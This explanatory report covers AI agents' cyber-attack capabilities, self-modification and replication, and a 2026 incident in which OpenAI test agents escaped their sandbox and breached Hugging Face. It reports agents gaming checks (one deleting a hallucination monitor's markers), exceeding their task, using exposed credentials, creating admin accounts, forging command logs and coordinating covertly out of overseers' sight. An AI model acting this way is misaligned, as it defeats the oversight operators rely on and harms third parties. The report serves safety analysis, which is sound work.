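A small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the chance of finishing a long task. If a 32-step attack ends at the first failure, and its steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of finishing is the chance of success per step raised to the 32nd power. A completion rate of 3 in 10 then implies a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and 6 in 10 implies about 98.4%. A gain of roughly two percentage points per step therefore doubles the number of finished attacks.

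| Success per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

The steps of a real attack are not independent, and some are much harder than others. A single hard step can stop most attempts at the same place, and an agent that misunderstands the network early on will make related mistakes later. The April results fit the simple model only loosely. If each step had a 96.3% chance of success, the unfinished attempts would have averaged about 12 steps, rather than the 18 observed. Difficult steps late in the attack could explain the gap, although ten attempts are too few to be sure.

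Agents can recover from errors, so it is also wrong to assume that one failure ends the attempt. Suppose an agent gets each step right on the first try 90% of the time. Without retries, it finishes 3% of its attempts. If it notices every failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99% and it finishes 72%. The agent must recognise that something went wrong and be able to undo the mistake, but it doesn't need to get better at any individual step.

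Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether models can carry out complete attacks, including recovering from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The scores do not show how much of the increase came from better recovery and how much from fewer initial mistakes.

### How fast cyber abilities are growing

AISI also calculates time horizons for a set of shorter hacking tasks. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a year, the horizon would multiply by about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

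Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI wrote in May that it could not yet tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI's tasks had the same problem as METR's. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

To keep results comparable over the years, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Without this limit, recent models succeed so often at the shorter tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit is low for these models (AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its range tests), so the published horizons understate what a well-funded user could achieve. The doubling time is more stable, since the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever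 single model was left out.

### A harder range without a planned route

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced results from AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers spent five months building it, gave it stronger security than The Last Ones, and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

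The agents started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an unrelated technical fault stopped one more. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of just under 80%, but GPT-6.2 Astra clearly did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

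Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The hours measure how long the agents worked, whereas a time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans. The agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

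A setup error made the task easier than AISI intended by letting the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation.

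### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and The Last Ones had no active defence at all. In a monitored network, a failed action can alert someone who then cuts off the intruder, so each retry carries a risk. If an agent makes 40 failed attempts and each has a 5% chance of getting it expelled, it has only a 13% chance of avoiding expulsion. An agent that succeeds on a range through persistence might do much worse against defenders, unless it can also avoid detection.

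Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly cautioned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy is also small and has no real users, forgotten old machines or cloud services. Some of these would make an attack harder, and others would give the attacker more ways in.

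Help Net Security reports that Haigh considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better scaffolds and larger budgets could improve the results. Speed may matter as much as stealth, because many organisations don't have a capable security team watching at all hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack of that length could begin after the staff went home and finish before anyone read the alerts.

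## What does it mean for an AI system to modify its own infrastructure?

An AI agent modifies its own infrastructure when it rewrites its scaffold (for example, by adding a search tool), reconfigures the machines, accounts or networks it runs on (for example, by switching off logging on its host machine), runs copies of itself elsewhere, or helps build its successor model. These actions require different kinds of access, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. Most of that evidence comes from work that people had asked for, so it is better evidence of what agents can do than of what they tend to do.

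### Rewriting the scaffold

An agent that can write software can in principle rewrite its own scaffold. The experimental system mentioned earlier, from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), does this repeatedly. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving mathematically that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

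The system starts with one simple coding agent. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then follows the same steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
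4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

No person approves the individual changes. The archive keeps agents with mediocre scores because a change that makes an agent worse at first can still lead to a better one. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, a single bad change held back the ones that followed.

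After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some drop in the gain is normal, because a search keeps the agents that did best on its own test tasks, and some of those agents did well by luck.

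The improvements were simple and left the model's weights unchanged. The agents gained the ability to view and replace part of a file instead of the whole file, for example, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The new scaffold also helped a model that was not used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the new one. A developer that tests a model with only one scaffold may therefore badly underestimate what it can do with another.

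Zhang and colleagues' agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes later agents that can edit another part of the design, the procedure they use to propose and apply changes to themselves. A weakness of earlier systems was that they based each change on one agent's attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses controlled comparisons between agents instead. By changing only the scaffold, it raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%.

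Scores from different systems are hard to compare. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results between 50.0% and 78.3% on subsets of SWE-bench, but the systems used different models, and one subset had only 60 tasks.

### An agent that disabled its own check

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to reduce one kind of hallucination. When Claude's input became very long, it sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything.

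To detect hallucinated tool calls, the scaffold recorded special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The agent still hallucinated tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

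This is reward hacking and a small unauthorised change to infrastructure. The researchers had allowed the agent to edit its own code, but not that part. They had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that agents gamed the score more often when those functions were visible. Hiding the check wasn't enough here because it relied on markers in code the agent could edit. The researchers noticed the problem because they kept a record of every change, and the sandbox limited the consequences.

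### Changing the machines, accounts and networks

The sandbox in those experiments also stopped the agents from modifying the host machine. Agents doing practical work often have wider access. They may be able to install software, restart services, create accounts, change account permissions, or open connections to other machines. These changes can persist after the agent stops and can affect everyone else who uses the system.

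Most of these are routine tasks for a human administrator, and companies now hand some of them to agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days. Claude was working on the infrastructure used to train models like itself, but at an engineer's request.

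The same command can be routine or unauthorised, depending on what the operator has allowed. The agent in the previous section found a full disk while repairing a backup. It would be doing its job if it deleted old temporary files, but deleting the security logs to free the same amount of space would also destroy the record of what it did. The operator may never have said to keep the logs, so the instruction to free space doesn't establish whether the agent had permission to delete them.

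The changes that matter most for loss of control are those that widen the agent's own access or make it harder for people to watch and stop it. An agent might make such a change for a harmless reason. For example, it might remove a security rule that blocks a download it needs to finish its task, but the rule would stay removed afterwards.

Even a low rate of such changes could produce many cases in a large company. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at once in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, so the monitor must have blocked over 21,000. The monitor also covers other dangerous actions, and some blocks were probably false alarms, so this total is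 not a count of attempted changes to infrastructure.

Unauthorised changes have also occurred outside controlled experiments, including some that agents made in OpenAI's research environment, which the next section describes.

### Running copies elsewhere

An agent that starts more agents through its developer's service increases the number of copies at work, but the developer still holds the weights and can shut all the copies down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines replication more strictly, as an agent deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the environment they run in. This kind of replication removes the developer's control, because people would have to find the machine running the replica before they could stop it.

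*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model normally cannot read its own weights, so it can't copy itself just by producing text. But an agent with access to the file that stores the weights can copy it like any other file. The main obstacles are getting that access, finding a suitable machine and making the copy run on it.

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, tests these obstacles separately, with tasks that cover obtaining computing power and other resources, extracting weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The institute reported that success rates on replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

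As with the network attacks, an agent is less likely to complete the whole sequence than its success rates on separate steps suggest. At 60% per step, it would complete four independent steps only 13% of the time. An agent that cannot obtain a machine cannot replicate at all, even if it can do every other step.

Newer studies test the whole process. In the earliest demonstrations, the agent already had access to the target machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, the agent had to gain access itself. It found and exploited a vulnerability in the target machine, then installed a working copy of itself there, including the full weights. The copy attacked the next machine in the same way, and the chain continued across three machines, each with a different vulnerability.

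This experiment combined vulnerability discovery, tool operation and replication in one process, but it depended on favourable conditions. The agent had access to its own weights, which customers of most commercial models do not, and each target had both an exploitable flaw and the hardware to run the model. A defender who watches for large transfers also has a good chance of noticing the copying. The weights of a model with 35 billion parameters take up about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about an hour and a half, and the largest models are far bigger.

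*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes two scenarios that test whether agents replicate without being told to. In one, the researchers ask an agent to balance the load on a service as demand changes, so making extra copies may be a sensible way to do the job. In the other, an automated process periodically shuts down running services to reclaim their resources, and the researchers check whether the agent replicates itself under that threat. Replication in the second scenario would be more worrying, particularly if the agent ignored limits on resources or instructions not to spread.

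### Helping to build the next model

AI systems can also help build their successors by writing training code, running experiments or repairing the training cluster. A system that could design and train its successor entirely by itself would be capable of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached this point, but it has published unusually detailed figures on how much of the development work Claude does.

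Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the best-known figure, and it may be slightly too low because the attribution misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

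Such percentages depend heavily on which code is counted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that models were writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share of merged code across the whole company at that time was closer to 50%.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of who decides what to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure in September 2026, which rates AI's role in the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research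 and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

A person still sets the task, so "leads" does not mean that Claude chooses the company's research direction. People also set the goal and the measure of success in advance when Anthropic asked models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

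Claude's judgement about what to do next is harder to assess. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. A separate Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

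### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

More code does not necessarily mean faster research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company concluded in its August risk report that AI had made internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be otherwise.

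Bottlenecks explain much of the gap. Thomas Kwa of METR, who stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with his model, considers the case where every piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, such as planning and review. If coding took half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase suggests that engineers now produce a lot of code that was not worth writing before. Anthropic gives the example of over 800 fixes that Claude made to a class of errors in April 2026, work that one engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The company also says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

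In November, METR published an outside assessment based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. AP (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

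This is consistent with Anthropic's August finding because the two use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period. If the pace has doubled since then and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.4 times as fast as before. AI would therefore make progress 2/1.4, or about 1.4, times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is well short of a doubling and close to the estimate of at least 1.5 times that Zvi cites from a later Anthropic document.

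### Why these measures need care

Claude does part of the work of measuring what Anthropic chooses to measure about Claude's contribution to its research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company extracted about 15,000 tasks from work records and Slack messages and categorized them. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own contribution, using two instances won't remove the error. Such a bias would have less effect on the rapid rise measured since February, provided that the raters and records stayed comparable.

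Staff surveys have a different problem, because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic believes the fourfold estimate from its March poll was somewhat too high.

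Outside assessment only partly solves these problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that public knowledge of this kind of automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

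### Changing the weights

None of these experiments or company accounts describes an AI system that altered its own weights without being asked. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights frozen and left self-directed retraining to future work. Palisade's agent copied its weights without changing them. Claude contributes to the training of later models, but Anthropic's staff assign and supervise that work.

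Companies disclose little about their internal systems, so this does not prove that it has never happened. It would take more than editing a scaffold. An agent would need write access to the stored weights or control of a training run, enough computing power to train, and a way to put the altered model into service.

| Kind of change | In the laboratory | In authorised use | Without authorisation |
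|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting its own scaffold | Zhang and colleagues' agents raised their SWE-bench score from 20% to 50% | Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code, but the published share does not single out scaffold code | One agent removed markers that it had been told to leave alone, inside a sandbox |
| Changing its machines, accounts and networks | Agents took administrative control of simulated company networks, though not of the machines they ran on | Claude diagnosed crashing jobs on Anthropic's training cluster and confirmed a fix | Agents made changes in OpenAI's research environment in 2026 |
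| Running copies elsewhere | Palisade's agent copied itself, with full weights, across three machines | Developers run many copies of a model but keep control of the weights | The replication experiments do not show this, because researchers arranged the conditions |
| Contributing to its successor | Mythos Preview sped up a small model's training code about 52 times | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 and "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August | *When AI builds itself* describes no case |

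## What happened when agents did all three in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On the way, they found previously unknown flaws in software, used outside services and other people's credentials, and changed systems they depended on. OpenAI had told them to attack practice targets inside the test, and nobody had told them to attack anything else.

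Two documents from 26 August give the fullest account. OpenAI's technical report describes what the agents did, with dates and times. An investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research focuses on how the agents worked together and why.

### The service that connected the agents

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, usually without internet access. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores software packages and fetches new ones from the internet.

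This arrangement had two weak points. The agents couldn't reach the internet, but they could reach a service that was connected to it. They also logged in to that service with shared credentials, so one agent could leave a file there for another to find.

### May: the first messages

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files stored on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and attempted to make the package service fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in the service. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database deliberately left a note asking any other agent to upload the missing file.

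Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the package service became a message board. This was tool operation of a kind OpenAI had not intended. The agents needed no exploit, because the shared credentials already let them write files.

By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. On the same day, agents in another experiment with limited web access found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay for further web requests.

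An internal team noticed one agent's messages and some of the forbidden internet access around this time. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the message board or its significance.

### June: administrator access

On 26 June, agents combined all three capabilities while taking ExploitGym, the test described earlier in which agents write exploits for known flaws. They found an unknown flaw in the package service, used it to turn their ordinary credentials into an administrator's, and then created two administrator accounts. Over the following days they installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service, and they shared the results on the message board. The accounts and add-ons did not depend on any one agent's run, so later agents could use them too.

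On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Scanning is normal in a hacking test, which may have made the activity look less serious than it was.

This phase ended on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the package service and it went down. The next day, responders found the unauthorised accounts and add-ons, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and removed the shared credentials from new runs. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

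### 7–10 July: out of the sandbox

Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They found and exploited other flaws in the rebuilt service. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that the release notes for JFrog's repaired version list eight vulnerabilities. Later that day, agents found a different way to leave messages in the service and started a new board.

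On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls stopped the second one from reaching the internet directly, so it went through the package service instead. Other agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. This let them send requests and run programs from outside OpenAI's network. The intrusion did not extend to Modal's own platform.

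Agents also tampered with the software supply inside OpenAI. In one run, an agent exploited another previously unknown flaw to plant an altered copy of a trusted program in the package service, aiming to get its own test target to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the altered copy.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. This step involved only tool operation, since the agent searched public material through a browser-like connection and the account owners had exposed the credentials by mistake.

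### 11–13 July: inside Hugging Face

Early on 11 July, an agent used the credentials to upload a dataset that exploited an unknown flaw in Hugging Face's software. When the company's servers processed the dataset, they exposed credentials for its internal systems. About eleven and a half hours later, agents used a second flaw to run their own commands on a production worker, one of the machines that process datasets for the live site.

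In less than 13 hours, they went from that one worker to administrator access on several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system. One agent edited a private repository and proposed merging the change, but it never reached the live product.

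The agents got in by finding vulnerabilities, then used tools to build on that access for three days. They changed infrastructure at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. The changes at Hugging Face were an attack on another organization's systems, but the changes to the package service are closer to what this report means by self-modification, because the agents ran in an environment that relied on that service. On 13 July, agents took control of the service again and forged new administrator credentials. OpenAI's chronology does not mention agents copying or altering a model's weights.

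Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of nearly three a minute. The company decoded most of the encrypted material with the help of open AI models. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

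### 16–21 July: working out whose agents they were

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Agents were still breaking into systems inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to restore administrator access. In another run, agents adapted a published exploit for a Linux flaw and escaped from their container. Agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster and created new connections that could have exposed part of it to the internet.

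A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. Much of the damage happened in between. By 14:43, agents had stolen more credentials and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They gained full control of a host machine at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. The alert came in time to limit the incident, but the response was slow compared with the agents.

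Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in to its own systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, 24 days after its staff decided to let the June run continue.

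### How outsiders investigated

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, studying the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

Their two main sources were a copy of the main message board from July and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts recorded each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. By matching messages to transcripts, they could usually tell which agent had written what.

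OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, powered about 5%.

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. A few others considered alerting a human, but none tried to. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

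### How the agents worked together

The agents divided the work without a person organising it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of theirs. Agents posted finished tools for others to use, and some set up personal mailboxes for messages from other agents. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

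Agents often failed to coordinate. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, too little time for any of them to respond.

Some experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the answer is marked. Agents therefore left behind small programs that reported to the board when the marking began. Others ran tests that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the rest could learn from the result.

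Agents also modified the software that carried out their commands, and learned to make the record show one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small tests, and the preparations were still visible in the record. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, but there is no sign that they succeeded in the period studied.

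This kind of infrastructure modification matters most for oversight because people rely on these records to find out what an agent did. According to their reasoning, however, the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic grading. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that agents tried to mislead people.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test was marked.

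Within hours of starting the board, many agents had already worked out from public material how to calculate the secrets that ExploitGym accepts as proof of success. But they had also read that the test includes a second check of whether the agent used the intended flaw. In their reasoning, they assumed that a calculated answer would fail this check, so they looked for ways to pass it by deception and for clues at Hugging Face about how it worked.

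OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. The agents could have submitted the calculated secrets and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

To estimate how common each motive was, Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 agents expressed interest in the marking program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the AI systems picked one main motive for each agent, they chose the marking program for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap because a record of an earlier attempt can also show how it was marked.

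Hugging Face has also become more cautious about motive. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July the company replaced its wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

### Reward hacking as the explanation

OpenAI describes the behaviour as reward hacking, which is consistent with either motive. The company attributes it to training, which gives a model a numerical reward for completing tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

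OpenAI gives two examples from its training records. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing system, copied the original and received the reward. In the other, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time from there. On a small scale, this second agent exploited a security weakness, operated tools and changed its own environment in a single task.

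Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Unauthorised communication stayed at about the same rate in that run, but a larger share of it was serious, such as sharing data. Some of the July agents had also been trained while the first message board existed.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so they came up about 47 times as often as the others, relative to their numbers. Agents with an impossible task kept looking for another way, when they could have finished a solvable one and stopped. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had more time to reason.

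Reward hacking doesn't explain everything the agents did, because some gave up their own chance of a good score to help others. Many of these agents had written that their score was already lost, because they had seen the calculated secret and expected the marking program to notice. They therefore expected to lose little by helping, but that doesn't explain why they helped. OpenAI suggests that training in teamwork carried over to situations where agents were supposed to work alone, and that agents adopted goals from one another's messages.

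The account of training comes from OpenAI, which alone has the full records. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose.

### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance. The investigation concentrated on 7–13 July, so it left out most of what happened in May and June and all of the later break-ins at OpenAI. It also did not examine whether the company's safeguards or response were adequate. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they point out.

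The evidence also had gaps. The researchers estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents communicated elsewhere. False entries in the transcripts could have hidden more than the researchers noticed.

There was too much material for the three researchers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to accept an agent's own view of what it was doing. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. The message count and the broad course of events are fairly reliable, because they come from records the researchers could check against each other, but the figures on motive and deception are much less reliable.

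### The conditions that made it possible

OpenAI had turned off its filters against dangerous cyber requests, as developers usually do in such tests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) emphasised this point when the news broke. The agents also ran without the instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial agents to stay within bounds, and without the second model that reviews their riskier actions. OpenAI's system for monitoring chains of thought did not cover these tests.

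The model that did most of the work was also unusual. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. It was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents had very large budgets and ran for days.

In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the same instructions and scaffold as its commercial products. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from the company and concern a situation it already understood, so they may overstate how well the same measures would work in a new one. The experiments still suggest that customers were much less likely to see this behaviour than OpenAI's own researchers.

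The missing safeguards do not fully explain what happened, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same ones removed and played a much smaller part. One of its agents reproduced an exploit on a Hugging Face worker, and others copied small amounts of private data. But most of the agents on the board ran on the research model, so its larger role is only weak evidence that the two models have different tendencies.

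### Other incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents, like OpenAI's, had broken into real organisations. Three of its models had breached three organisations during cyber evaluations that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. A misconfigured test can let an agent reach real systems without defeating its isolation. These breaches are therefore weaker evidence than the Hugging Face incident about whether agents can escape, but stronger evidence about what they do when a boundary is missing.

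The UK AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour in its own cyber tests, counting 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report when they note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

| Incident | How agents passed the intended limits | Capabilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | Shared credentials allowed the messages, and a flaw in the package service gave internet access | Exploiting a flaw and operating tools |
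| OpenAI package service, 26 June to 4 July | Defeated access controls with an unknown flaw | All three |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 8–13 July | Defeated isolation with several unknown flaws | All three |
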